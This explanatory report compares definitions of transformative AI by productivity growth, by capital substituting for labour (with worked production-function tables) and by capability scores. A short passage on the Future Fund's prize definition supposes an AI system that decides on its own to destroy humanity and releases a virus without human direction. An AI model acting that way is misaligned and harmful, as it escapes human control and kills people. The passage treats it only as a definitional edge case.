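# Defining Transformative AI by Economic Substitution or by Capability

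## What transformative AI means and why definitions differ

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is artificial intelligence that causes a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term in this sense goes back to Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which laid the groundwork for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Economists, forecasters and policy researchers have since adopted the term, but they use different tests for it. Some look for a jump in productivity growth. Others ask whether a machine can do every job that people do, or whether machines can substitute for workers so readily that the economy could grow without more workers.

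Writers use "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. Some apply it to changes like those that followed electricity or the internal combustion engine, as *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* points out, while others reserve it for changes as drastic as the coming of farming or industry. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone responded by splitting the term into levels in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Open Philanthropy published a short note just to clarify how extreme a change it meant. This report concerns the larger sense, which is no longer confined to specialists. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning of an economic transformation larger and much faster than the industrial revolution. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced the statement as *We Must Act Now*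 (2026).

### Labour, capital and power

Economists divide the inputs of production into labour, which is human work, and capital, which here means every other productive input, such as machines, buildings, data centres and software. An AI system is therefore capital, however closely its work resembles an employee's. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* describes the labour share as the share of output paid as wages; the capital share is the rest. The labour share has long been fairly stable in industrialised countries. Since most people live mainly from their work, a lasting fall would change who has a claim on what the economy produces.

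*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the American labour share at 60 percent today. It presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the labour share drops to 45 percent. Pay in cognitive occupations ends up 11.5 percent below the path it would have followed without AI, while pay in all other occupations ends up 34 percent above it. The labour share falls because output grows faster than pay.

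Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches skilled people across cognitive tasks. Its definitions vary as much as those of TAI, and some writers treat the two as nearly the same.

Power concentration means that a small group gains control over other people, who can no longer check that control. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) wrote that whoever has an edge in AI could acquire massive influence and do lasting damage by misusing it. Labour is relevant because people whose work others need can withhold it.

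### Karnofsky's definition of 2016

Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI is AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the ...". He thought this left a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition with three criteria, and AI that meets any one of them counts as transformative.

One criterion covers AI systems that could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology, provided that people come to credit that technology as the most significant driver of a transition of the required size. The systems only need to be able to work unaided. Karnofsky expected that human scientists might keep working with them, and that the two together might be faster than the systems alone. The criterion tests capability but also depends on an outcome, because nobody can say that a technology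 drove a transition until the transition has happened.

Another criterion is that AI can perform, unaided, the tasks that accounted in 2016 for the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or for more than half of total world wages, at a cost in the same range as that of employing people. A system that can do an accountant's job only at fifty times her salary would replace no accountants and would fail this test because of its cost, though it would pass a test of ability alone. Well-paid work makes up a larger share of wages than of jobs, so AI that excelled at office work but was useless in fields and kitchens might reach the wage threshold well before the jobs threshold.

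The date in the criterion also matters. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal object to milestones of the form "AI can do 80 percent of human tasks" because the set of human tasks changes as machines take tasks over. Machines have probably already automated more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800, and people still work, but on other things. Karnofsky avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks at 2016, but a machine could in principle pass his test while new kinds of work kept everyone employed.

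The remaining criterion covers surveillance, autonomous weapons or any other technology with AI at its centre, if it becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition. This criterion does not depend on a comparison with human workers, or on growth or wages. Karnofsky's example was a leap in surveillance that comes from cutting the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data, though he added that whether this would count depends on how it played out.

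Karnofsky's founding document already contained all the later competing tests: one based on what AI can do, one close to the replacement of paid labour, and one based on AI's effect on the world, which concerns force more than production. He wrote that neither of his two definitions strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. AI could have a capability on the detailed definition's list without causing a transition, or cause one in a way the list does not cover.

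Karnofsky also meant TAI to be, for the most part, a lower bar than AGI or superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human in virtually every domain), because the impact might come from AI outperforming people in only a few domains. Not all later writers have followed him. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites his rough definition with approval, then defines TAI as a suite of algorithms that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. This makes the bar for TAI somewhat higher than the bar for AGI. An AI system that sped up science as much as the industrial revolution sped up technology, but could do little else, would meet Karnofsky's definition and fall far short of the paper's.

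### Three kinds of definition

Most definitions in use belong to one of three kinds, according to what would have to be true for the answer to be yes.

An outcome definition identifies TAI by effects of a stated size, such as a multiple of past productivity growth. Economists most readily cite the example from Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, which the next part discusses in detail. A capability definition identifies TAI by what a system can do, whether or not anyone deploys it. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* describes machines that would fully automate human labour only "if implemented". Under a substitution definition, TAI is AI that makes capital a gross substitute for labour, which means that production shifts readily from one to the other when their relative price changes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution.

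The review by Trammell and Korinek shows how closely substitution and outcome definitions can be related. It defines transformative AI by its outcomes, as AI that breaks the long stability of growth in output per person, of the labour share, or of both. In the first class of models it examines, AI makes capital a better substitute for labour or automates tasks, so that capital can in effect reproduce itself. Substitution in these models typically causes the outcomes in the definition, with growth speeding up and the labour share falling.

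The terms "AGI" and "TAI" don't reliably indicate whether a definition is based on outcomes or capabilities. Beckstead and colleagues gave "AGI" an outcome definition. When Open Philanthropy ran a successor to their contest, it kept the term but redefined it as AI that one can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, economists who elsewhere define TAI by productivity growth, used a capability definition in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, written for a conference in September 2025. They borrowed a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describing TAI as a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in virtually all cognitive domains, each working 10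 to 100 times faster than a human.

They had a good reason to switch. They were asking contributors to suppose that the technology exists and work out what follows. If they had defined it as whatever multiplies productivity growth, it would have raised productivity growth by definition.

### Defining TAI by growth

According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines TAI as AI that increases total factor productivity growth by at least 3 to 5 times its historical averages.

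Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with the combined quantity of inputs that went into it. Labour productivity, by contrast, is simply output per hour worked, as the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* explains, and it rises whenever workers get more equipment. TFP growth is what remains of output growth once one has accounted for extra hours and extra capital, which is why the research organisation RAND calls it a residual. In the standard arithmetic:

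TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × labour growth)

Suppose output and the capital stock each grow by 3 percent in a year, hours worked grow by 1 percent, and labour's share of income is 60 percent. Capital then accounts for 1.2 points of the growth and labour for 0.6. The remaining 1.2 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which includes better technology, better organisation, and anything else that lets the same inputs yield more.

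Such a definition is attractive because people can accept it without first settling how AI affects the economy. Wladawsky-Berger quotes Brynjolfsson and colleagues as allowing for three routes: AI might make radically new goods, services or production processes possible, make cognitive labour abundant relative to everything else, or give rise to new kinds of economic organisation. People who disagree about which of these will happen, or about whether machines can be intelligent at all, can still agree on what would count as evidence of an enormous change. The definition also suits people concerned with living standards or public budgets, because the economic effect is what they care about.

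However, whether a technology meets the threshold of three to five times historical average growth can depend on the years used as the baseline. According to The Japan Times' *Productivity revolution* (2021), American TFP grew by 0.5 percent a year in the five years before COVID-19 and by about 2 percent a year in the business sector between 1996 and 2004, when retailers and wholesalers adopted digital methods. Three to five times the lower figure is 1.5 to 2.5 percent, so that earlier adoption of digital methods would have counted as transformative. Three to five times the higher figure is 6 to 10 percent. The phrase "historical averages" suggests a longer period than either, but the definition needs to specify which period. The 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues mentions a much higher rival threshold of at least 30 percent annual growth in real output, about ten times the average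 of the industrial age.

Using TFP rather than output was meant to leave the definition open to every mechanism, but it could miss the one in which machines replace workers outright and then multiply. *The Economics of p(doom)* holds that once AI can do all the work, output growth could rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. In the limiting case, capital earns all income, so TFP growth is output growth minus capital growth. If both grow by 25 percent, TFP growth is 25 − 25 = 0. The economy would double in size about every three years with no TFP growth, because growth accounting would attribute the whole increase to extra capital. The transition to that state would probably register as TFP growth, since each newly automated task gets cheaper, but much would depend on how statisticians price computers.

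Outcome definitions of any sort have two further faults. The first is that they can identify TAI only after a delay. Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI scenarios, stresses that the date someone develops TAI differs from the date it transforms society, and an outcome test can detect only the second. One year of high growth would prove little, so the delay is longer still, and nobody has fixed how long. In the interview *Phil Trammell on Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Trammell said that runaway growth would have to continue long enough to feel like "a pretty wild event", and that he had no precise rule. The second fault is that the statistics may miss part of AI's effect. In a chapter summarised by Agrawal and colleagues, Coyle and Poquiz find that measures of GDP overlook free goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services, and AI produces both.

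The other fault is that AI's largest effect might not appear as economic growth. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, faced this problem in 2022 when it offered prizes for analysis that shifted its forecasts. Its definition of AGI starts with complete substitution. For any person in any job, some computer program can do the same job for $25 an hour or less, and there are companies whose managers and workers are all AIs. Beckstead's announcement also counts AGI as having arrived if AI systems power "a comparably profound transformation (in economic terms or otherwise)". It adds that human extinction, or a drastic curtailment of humanity's future, would count automatically, even though it may not appear as rapid GDP growth.

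A reader objected that the definition's wording would count a case as AGI even if it involved no general intelligence. For example, someone might use a narrow AI tool to design a virus that they could not have designed without it, and the virus might destroy humanity. The organisers replied that they would not count this case. They would probably count one in which an AI system itself decided to destroy humanity, then developed and released the virus without human direction, even if AI could not yet match the economic output of full automation.

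That answer is reasonable, but it gives up much of what made the outcome definition attractive. Deciding whether the catastrophe qualifies now requires knowing what the system did by itself and what a person did with it, which is a question about capability and mechanism. Leaving catastrophe out would keep the definition simple, but then AI could end civilisation and still not count as transformative.

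### What the choice changes

Forecasters use the definition to decide whether a prediction has come true. The Future Fund put the chance of AGI arriving by 2043 at 20 percent and offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved that figure to 10 or 45 percent. With that much money at stake, it matters whether an AI that designs a virus meets the definition.

The definition also determines how evidence bears on a forecast. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of TAI within twenty years at 10 percent or more. He based this partly, though with limited weight, on a survey that asked AI researchers when machines would be able to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Their answers implied a 10 percent chance of such machines by 2024 (the median) or 2034 (the mean). Karnofsky thought nearly any AI that met this standard would also count as TAI, so he could treat the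 survey's probabilities as rough minimums for TAI. Someone who thinks TAI requires more than human-level AI would have to treat them as rough maximums. Two forecasters could therefore accept all the survey's figures and agree about what machines will be able to do, yet give different probabilities for TAI.

The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues similarly meets some definitions but not others. They describe its effects as transformative, with GDP growing by 15 percent a year by 2030, but that is half the growth required by the 30 percent standard. The scenario also falls short of machines that do every valuable task better than people, because AI does not affect physical work in the model.

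Some events that matter to the study of power may not show up in growth figures. A government that could watch its whole population with a handful of staff might stay in office indefinitely in a stagnant economy. Karnofsky's criterion on surveillance and weapons could cover this case, but a productivity threshold could not. Productivity could also grow at four times its old rate while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers and soldiers. People who hope to check a concentration of power have to act while they still have some leverage, and it may be too late by the time several years of revised productivity statistics are available. A capability test can provide earlier warning, but it doesn't show whether anyone has put the system to use or whether those in power have stopped depending on other people's work. Only the substitution definition starts from that dependence,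 in its economic form.

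## Defining it by the substitution of capital for labour

Trammell and Korinek at first counted AI as transformative if it broke the long stability of growth or of the labour share. In their September 2025 revision, they instead count AI as transformative if it allows capital to "become a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own". The review, published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, still includes faster growth and a falling labour share, but as consequences that Trammell and Korinek derive from the definition. A critic can therefore accept the definition and dispute the consequences.

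The new test comes from an explanation of why modern economies grow as slowly as they do. People can turn part of what they produce into more machines, but not into more workers. As long as production needs both, the scarcity of labour limits output, and extra machines help less and less. Sustained growth has therefore depended on technology that makes each worker more productive. In developed countries, that technology has advanced by about 2 percent a year since the industrial revolution.

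Korinek (2024) places this in a longer history, starting before industrialisation, when land was the scarce input. Populations grew until the land could feed no more people, so an extra worker's labour was worth little. Machines and steady technical progress loosened that limit and made labour the scarce input. This pushed up wages and raised living standards in advanced economies to about twenty times their earlier level. AI and robots that could do people's work would make labour reproducible too, since anyone who wanted more of it could build more machines.

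### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily capital can replace labour. The idea goes back to John Hicks's *Theory of Wages* (1932), as de La Grandville and Solow (2016) note in *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth*. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers, σ is the percentage by which firms increase the number of machines they use per worker. If σ is 2, firms use 2 percent more machines per worker, so their spending on machines rises relative to their spending on workers. If σ is 0.5, they use only half a percent more, so their relative spending on machines falls.

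If the number of machines per worker rises by 1 percent, their relative price has to fall by 1/σ percent before firms will employ them all. When σ is below 1, the price falls proportionally more than the quantity rises, so the owners of machines receive a smaller share of income. When σ is above 1, they receive a larger share. Trammell and Korinek, in the longer early version of their review, illustrate this with consumer goods. Food is a poor substitute for other things, so people spent a larger share of their income on it when it was scarcer. Factory goods are a good substitute for handmade ones, so people spent a larger share on them as they became plentiful.

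Economists call two inputs gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026), a model of developing economies, gives the usual interpretation that cheaper AI leads firms to replace workers with machines when σ is above 1, but raises what a worker adds to output, and so the demand for labour, when σ is below 1. This is a fair guide to the mix of inputs firms choose but a poor guide to wages, because two inputs can be gross substitutes while each still makes the other more productive. The model also applies σ only to AI and workers and keeps traditional capital in a separate layer with an elasticity of one, whereas Trammell and Korinek's definition concerns capital as a whole.

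### The production function and the capital share

Trammell and Korinek use a standard formula in which σ stays the same whatever the quantities of the inputs:

Y = (a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is the stock of capital and L is the amount of labour. A is the productivity of capital and B the productivity of labour, so AK and BL are the effective quantities of the two inputs. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital. The parameter ρ expresses σ on a more convenient scale. It is negative when σ is below 1, zero when σ equals 1, positive when σ is above 1, and 1 when the inputs are perfect substitutes and σ is infinite. The outer exponent, 1/ρ, ensures that doubling both inputs doubles output. Because this exponent is undefined at ρ = 0, economists use the formula's limit there, the Cobb–Douglas function (AK)^a(BL)^(1−a).

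To get the capital share, assume that markets are competitive, so that a unit of capital earns whatever one more unit would add to output. Differentiating the formula gives that addition as aA^ρK^(ρ−1)Y^(1−ρ). Multiplying it by the number of units, K, gives the total income of capital, and dividing by Y gives the share:

capital share = a(AK)^ρ / (a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ)

If capital accumulates while labour stays the same, only (AK)^ρ changes. It grows when ρ is positive and shrinks when ρ is negative, and the capital share rises or falls with it.

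For example, suppose several economies differ only in σ, with a equal to 0.4 and A, B, K and L all equal to 1. Each starts with an output of 1 and a capital share of 40 percent. Now suppose each has ten times as much capital and the same number of workers.

| σ | ρ | Output (1 at the start) | Capital share (40% at the start) | Wage (1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.56 | 6% | 2.44 |
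| 1 | 0 | 2.51 | 40% | 2.51 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.48 | 68% | 1.86 |
| infinite | 1 | 4.60 | 87% | 1.00 |

At σ = 0.5, the capital term is 0.4 × 10⁻¹ = 0.04, so capital's share is 0.04 / 0.64, or about 6 percent. At σ = 2, the capital term is 0.4 × √10 ≈ 1.26, so capital's share is 1.26 / 1.86, or about 68 percent.

When σ is 1, the share stays at 40 percent however much capital there is. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that this became a problem for growth theory because the early models used the Cobb–Douglas form, which rules out by assumption that technology could benefit capital at labour's expense. The more general formula removes that restriction.

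Output in the σ = 0.5 economy also can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67, even with unlimited machines, unless the economy gets more workers or better ones. Labour is a bottleneck in this sense, and Trammell and Korinek's TAI would be whatever removes that bottleneck.

### Machines that build machines

The removal is easiest to follow under perfect substitution, where the formula reduces to a sum (with the weights folded into A and B):

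Y = AK + BL

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose that ten machines can build three more in a year (A = 0.3), that the economy saves a third of its output, and that machines never wear out. Output starts at 100, of which machines produce 40 and people 60. The savings buy about 33 new machines, which add 10 to output the following year. Savings are then 10 percent larger, and so is the next addition to output. Output therefore grows by 10 percent a year, the saving rate times A, with no new workers or technology. After 24 years it is about ten times its starting level. People still produce 60, but that is only 6 percent of the total, and the labour share keeps falling towards zero.

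If A rises as well, growth accelerates. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. Trammell and Korinek also expect inventors to shift towards improving machines, because this is more profitable than improving workers' tools once labour no longer limits output.

The return on capital in this economy equals A, and a higher return might make people save more or less. Trammell and Korinek show that even if they save less, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating while A keeps growing, unless people become ever less willing to trade consumption today for consumption later as they grow richer.

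A better-known objection is that natural resources will run out. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent, with no noticeable rise, and point out that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. They also model a fixed resource, which they call land, with a constant share of income. In this model, accumulating machines is no longer enough for permanent growth, because each machine has less land to work with. Technology has to improve too, but its effect is much larger than before. Steady growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the land share, so with a land share of 5 percent, progress of 1 percent a year would yield growth of 20 percent. On a strict reading, capital never drives growth entirely "on its own" if any land is scarce, and the definition works only if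 it allows some help from technology. Trammell and Korinek treat the difference as a technicality when the land share is this small, which seems right for any period that people now alive would care about.

The International Center for Law & Economics raises a different objection in *Why humans are probably not headed for the glue factory*. It accepts that any cost advantage would drive firms to use AI alone if AI were a perfect substitute for labour, but says the argument depends almost entirely on that assumption. This is a fair objection to anyone who forecasts perfect substitution. It has less force against Trammell and Korinek's definition, which requires only a "close enough" substitute, though how close the substitute must be remains an open question.

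### How close is close enough

Trammell and Korinek use "gross substitute" and "close enough to drive growth" interchangeably, and people who cite them often keep only "gross substitute". The two tests differ, because capital can be a gross substitute for labour in an economy that still stops growing.

When ρ is positive and capital grows very large, the labour term in the formula becomes negligible beside the capital term, and output approaches a^(1/ρ)AK. At σ = 2 and a = 0.4, each unit of capital then yields 0.4²A, or 0.16A. At σ = 1.05 and the same a, the exponent 1/ρ rises to 21, and each unit yields about four billionths of A. Capital is a gross substitute for labour in both economies, but in the second a large stock of machines produces almost nothing without people.

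Machines also wear out. Capital keeps growing only if the part of its yield that people save exceeds what they lose to depreciation:

saving rate × A·a^(1/ρ) > depreciation rate

The next table shows how the economy from the earlier example (a = 0.4, A = B = 1, and K = L = 1 at the start) changes over time with a saving rate of 25 percent, depreciation of 5 percent a year, no new technology and no extra workers.

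| σ | What happens to output | Capital share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Growth stops at 2.9 times the starting level | 40% |
| 1.05 | Growth stops at 3.1 times | 43% |
| 2 | Growth stops at 32 times | 89% |
| 3 | Growth never stops and settles at 1.3% a year | tends to 100% |
| infinite | Growth never stops and settles at 5% a year | tends to 100% |

With these numbers the threshold for permanent growth is a σ of about 2.3, but if machines were twice as productive (A = 2), an economy with σ = 2 would also grow for ever. De La Grandville (2007), in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, had already pointed to a threshold value of σ in the standard growth model. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner note that the threshold may lie anywhere above 1, depending on the other parameters, and that growth through accumulation does not need perfect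 substitution.

The table counts against both readings of the definition. If TAI means that σ exceeds 1, then a rise from 1 to 1.05 makes AI transformative, though hardly anyone would notice the difference. Output ends up at 3.1 times its starting level instead of 2.9, and labour's share of income falls by three points. If TAI means that capital can sustain growth for ever, then the economy with σ = 2 doesn't qualify, even though output multiplies by 32 without any inventions and labour's share falls from 60 percent to 11. The phrase "close enough" is vague, but justifiably so, because the effect on the economy depends on how far σ rises above 1, together with the saving rate and the productivity of machines.

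This problem is hard to see in the early version of Trammell and Korinek's review because its formula has no weights. Without them, output approaches AK at any σ above 1, so gross substitution seems to be enough for growth if one ignores depreciation. But changing σ in that formula also changes the economy's starting point. With one unit of each input, output is 4 at σ = 2 and about two million at σ = 1.05. Weights keep the starting point fixed, so changing σ changes only the ease of substitution.

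The same formula gives the output that would be lost if everyone stopped working. At any σ of 1 or less, output would fall to zero, and at σ = 1.05 the loss would still be nearly total. At σ = 2, output would fall by 84 percent in the starting economy and by 54 percent once capital had grown tenfold. Labour earns only 32 percent of income in the latter case, so the labour share understates the loss. A σ slightly above 1 is therefore only a weak sign that workers are losing leverage over those who employ or govern them, and a labour share of 32 percent does not mean that two-thirds of that leverage has gone.

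All this assumes that an economy has a single σ to measure. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) repeats the old objection that capital is a collection of very different things, which may not add up to one quantity with one stable elasticity. Trammell and Korinek also allow that σ may vary with the relative abundance of capital and labour. Existing estimates of σ and models that divide production into many tasks are relevant to this problem, but the definition is subject to it regardless.

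### Rising wages with a falling labour share

In the simplest models, the average wage rises when machines can substitute for workers, although people often assume that workers must become poorer. The average wage is the labour share times output per worker, and output per worker can rise faster than the labour share falls.

At σ = 2 in the example, the labour share falls with the square root of output and the wage rises with the square root of output. If output grows a hundredfold, the labour share drops from 60 percent to 6 percent, but each worker earns ten times as much as before. Wages rise because capital and labour still complement each other a little, so whatever people do slightly differently from machines becomes valuable as machines multiply. Wages stagnate in this model only if capital and labour are perfect substitutes, because extra machines then do not make workers more productive.

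Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots with immigration. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the natives, wages return to their original level once the economy has built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, both groups gain from trade. Natives in the jobs that newcomers do best may lose, but natives' total wages must rise.

That "must" depends on there being only two inputs. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) separates AI from other physical capital and examines the effect of adding AI while everything else stays fixed. More AI lowers the labour share if σ between labour and AI is above 1, but it lowers the wage only if σ is above about 3. Between those values, workers get a higher wage but a smaller share of income. A fixed supply of land has a similar effect in Trammell and Korinek's model. If technology improves only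 capital, wages rise as long as ρ is below the combined income share of capital and labour, which means σ below 20 when land's share is 5 percent. If labour and capital are perfect substitutes and land is scarce, wages fall towards zero.

Wages can also fall because workers have less equipment. Suppose the economy can use capital either for robots that work alone or for tools that people work with. When robots improve, owners move capital from tools to robots until both earn the same return. Each worker then has fewer tools and produces less. If tools earn a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages fall unless labour-augmenting technology improves at least half as fast as robots do.

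The substitution definition predicts the labour share much better than it predicts the wage. Trammell and Korinek make the same point, and find that theory gives little indication of whether the total wage bill will rise or fall in the limit of automation. People who worry about poverty will find this unsatisfying, but it may matter less for the study of power. A worker whose pay has risen tenfold in an economy that has grown a hundredfold is rich by today's standards, but the economy depends much less on her work.

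### Growth without a general replacement of workers

There is also a way for capital to drive growth while workers keep their share. Suppose that machines can build machines without human help, but that consumer goods (meals, haircuts, lessons) still need people. Trammell and Korinek write this as two equations:

growth of the capital stock = sAK − dK

C = ((1 − s)K)^α L^(1−α)

C is the output of consumer goods, s and d are the rates of saving and depreciation, and α is capital's share of income in the consumer sector. The first equation has no labour in it, so the capital stock can grow exponentially by itself. The second has the Cobb–Douglas form, in which income shares are constant. If α is 0.4 and the capital stock grows by 25 percent a year, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, and workers still receive 60 percent of the income from making consumer goods.

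An economy like that would double its consumption about every seven years by accumulating capital. It seems to meet the test of capital driving growth on its own, although capital isn't a gross substitute for labour outside the machine-building sector. Trammell and Korinek set the case aside because it requires σ to be exactly 1 for consumer goods. If σ were higher, the labour share would fall after all, and if it were lower, a lack of labour would hold consumption back. They add that the case is not absurd, since in recent decades manufacturing has used more and more capital while demand for people in consumer services has stayed high.

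Ignoring an edge case is reasonable for their purposes, but less so for someone asking who depends on whom. Machines that make machines without human help would give their owners a growing stock of physical capacity that strikes could not interrupt. Yet the labour share could stay steady, because people would still pay other people for services such as haircuts.

The definition and its intended meaning can also differ when AI automates research. Karnofsky counted AI that could do the work of scientists unaided as transformative, provided that a large enough transition followed. The substitution definition in Trammell and Korinek's review concerns production, and they treat the automation of research separately. If only research is automated and everything else still needs labour, the long-run effect can be modest. In one common model, with an estimate of how quickly new ideas get harder to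 find, the growth rate of technology rises from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

The period before that long run might be much more eventful. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. By their calculation, this capacity has been doubling about every ten months. They also describe conditions in which automated research would produce explosive growth even if production still needed workers. For instance, large AI systems may suffer less than human teams from duplicated effort, and firms could run many copies of the best researcher. Automated researchers would presumably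 work on automating production, which would soon bring about TAI in the full sense. Until then, though, AI could be producing most of the world's science without counting as transformative on the substitution definition.

### Stricter and looser versions

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a survey of policy proposals by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), uses the strict definition from *The Economics of p(doom)*, under which machines do every economically valuable task better than people. It also translates the definition into a production function. Production requires both physical capital, which includes computers and robots, and cognitive work, which either people or AI can supply. The parameter ω plays the same role between people and AI as ρ. If ω is negative, AI is a tool that people use. If it is positive, the economy has TAI, which can perform all the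 essential tasks alone.

The verbal definition is much stricter than the condition on ω. An ω of 0.05 is positive, so it puts the economy in the world of TAI, but it corresponds to a σ of about 1.05, at which AI without people would accomplish almost nothing unless its weight in the formula were close to 1. The translation does improve on the simpler model by separating the software from the machines that run it. Once AI can supply the cognitive work, computers and robots become the scarce input, and their share of income rises towards 100 percent. Growiec and colleagues expect this to widen inequality, because nearly all income goes to whoever owns the hardware.

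Full automation in the strict sense requires more than AI that is better than people at every task, because such AI may still not be a perfect substitute for them. *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, from British Progress, explains that when computing power is limited and AI is far better than people at some tasks but only slightly better at others, it makes sense to use the computing power where AI's lead is greatest and leave other work to people. Suppose an AI system is a hundred times as productive as a person at designing chips and twice as productive at checking invoices. Computing time spent on invoices is taken from chip design, where AI's advantage is much larger, so a firm might still hire a person to check the invoices. If AI's advantage were about the same on every task, people would have no relative advantage at any of them, and capital would be a perfect substitute for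 labour. The work left to people may not pay well, however.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) use a much looser definition in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. They define TAI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans for at least 50 percent of economically useful work, whether through one general system or many narrow ones together.

There is no reason in the theory of substitution to set the threshold at half. If the other half of the work remains indispensable and only people can do it, labour is still the bottleneck and the economy cannot grow by adding machines alone. Machines have probably already taken over most of the work of 1800 without making capital a gross substitute for labour. A threshold of 50 percent could therefore be met by an upheaval in the labour market in which millions of people change occupation but the economy needs workers as much as ever.

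Gruetzemacher and colleagues knew that their definition was ambiguous, so they asked about five more specific scenarios when they surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. Of the 406 people they contacted, 164 completed the questionnaire. Without using the term "transformative AI", they asked when AI systems would be able to perform 50, 90 or 99 percent of the tasks that people were then paid to do, at or above the level of a typical human. For the two higher percentages, they asked separately about collections of narrow systems and about a single broadly capable system. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5 percent of tasks, and gave narrow systems an even chance of being able to do 50 percent within ten years, 90 percent within 25 and 99 percent within 50. Fifteen people gave an answer that amounted to "never" for at least one scenario.

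The median forecast for half of all tasks was thus 2028. But the definition refers to AI replacing people, and respondents forecast only when it would be feasible for AI to do the tasks. A respondent could answer "ten years" while expecting firms to take another thirty to use the technology, or people to be doing different work by then.

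## Defining it by what a system can do

A capability definition sets a standard of performance, and a system qualifies as soon as it meets that standard. Predicting when that will happen requires only forecasts of when AI will be able to do human tasks, like those Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected.

Capability definitions differ widely in which tasks a system must be able to do. Some cover all human thinking, while others cover paid work, or only the part of it that people can do from home. A few cover a single activity, such as writing the software for new AI systems, because automating it could speed up everything else.

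### The breadth of human cognition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. The paper's 33 authors include Erik Brynjolfsson, who elsewhere defines TAI by productivity growth. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests.

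The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total, and each divides into narrower ones with marks of their own. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, carries four points for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding other people's mental states, and one each for planning and adaptation. An examiner sets the system tasks like those that psychologists set people, then adds up the marks. A total of 100 percent means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models in this way:

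| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

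Both models scored zero on memory storage, which means neither could reliably learn something one day and recall it the next, such as the ending of a draft novel a user had shown it. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores are useful mainly to illustrate the method.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can run this test using the best tests available at the time and publish their own estimates. It leaves out physical skills and the specialised know-how that employers pay for, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and cheaply than people.

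### Paid work and remote work

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this definition, an examiner would need a list of the work people do, a way to weight it by value, and a record of how well people do it. The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, which humans a system has to outperform, or who the examiner would be.

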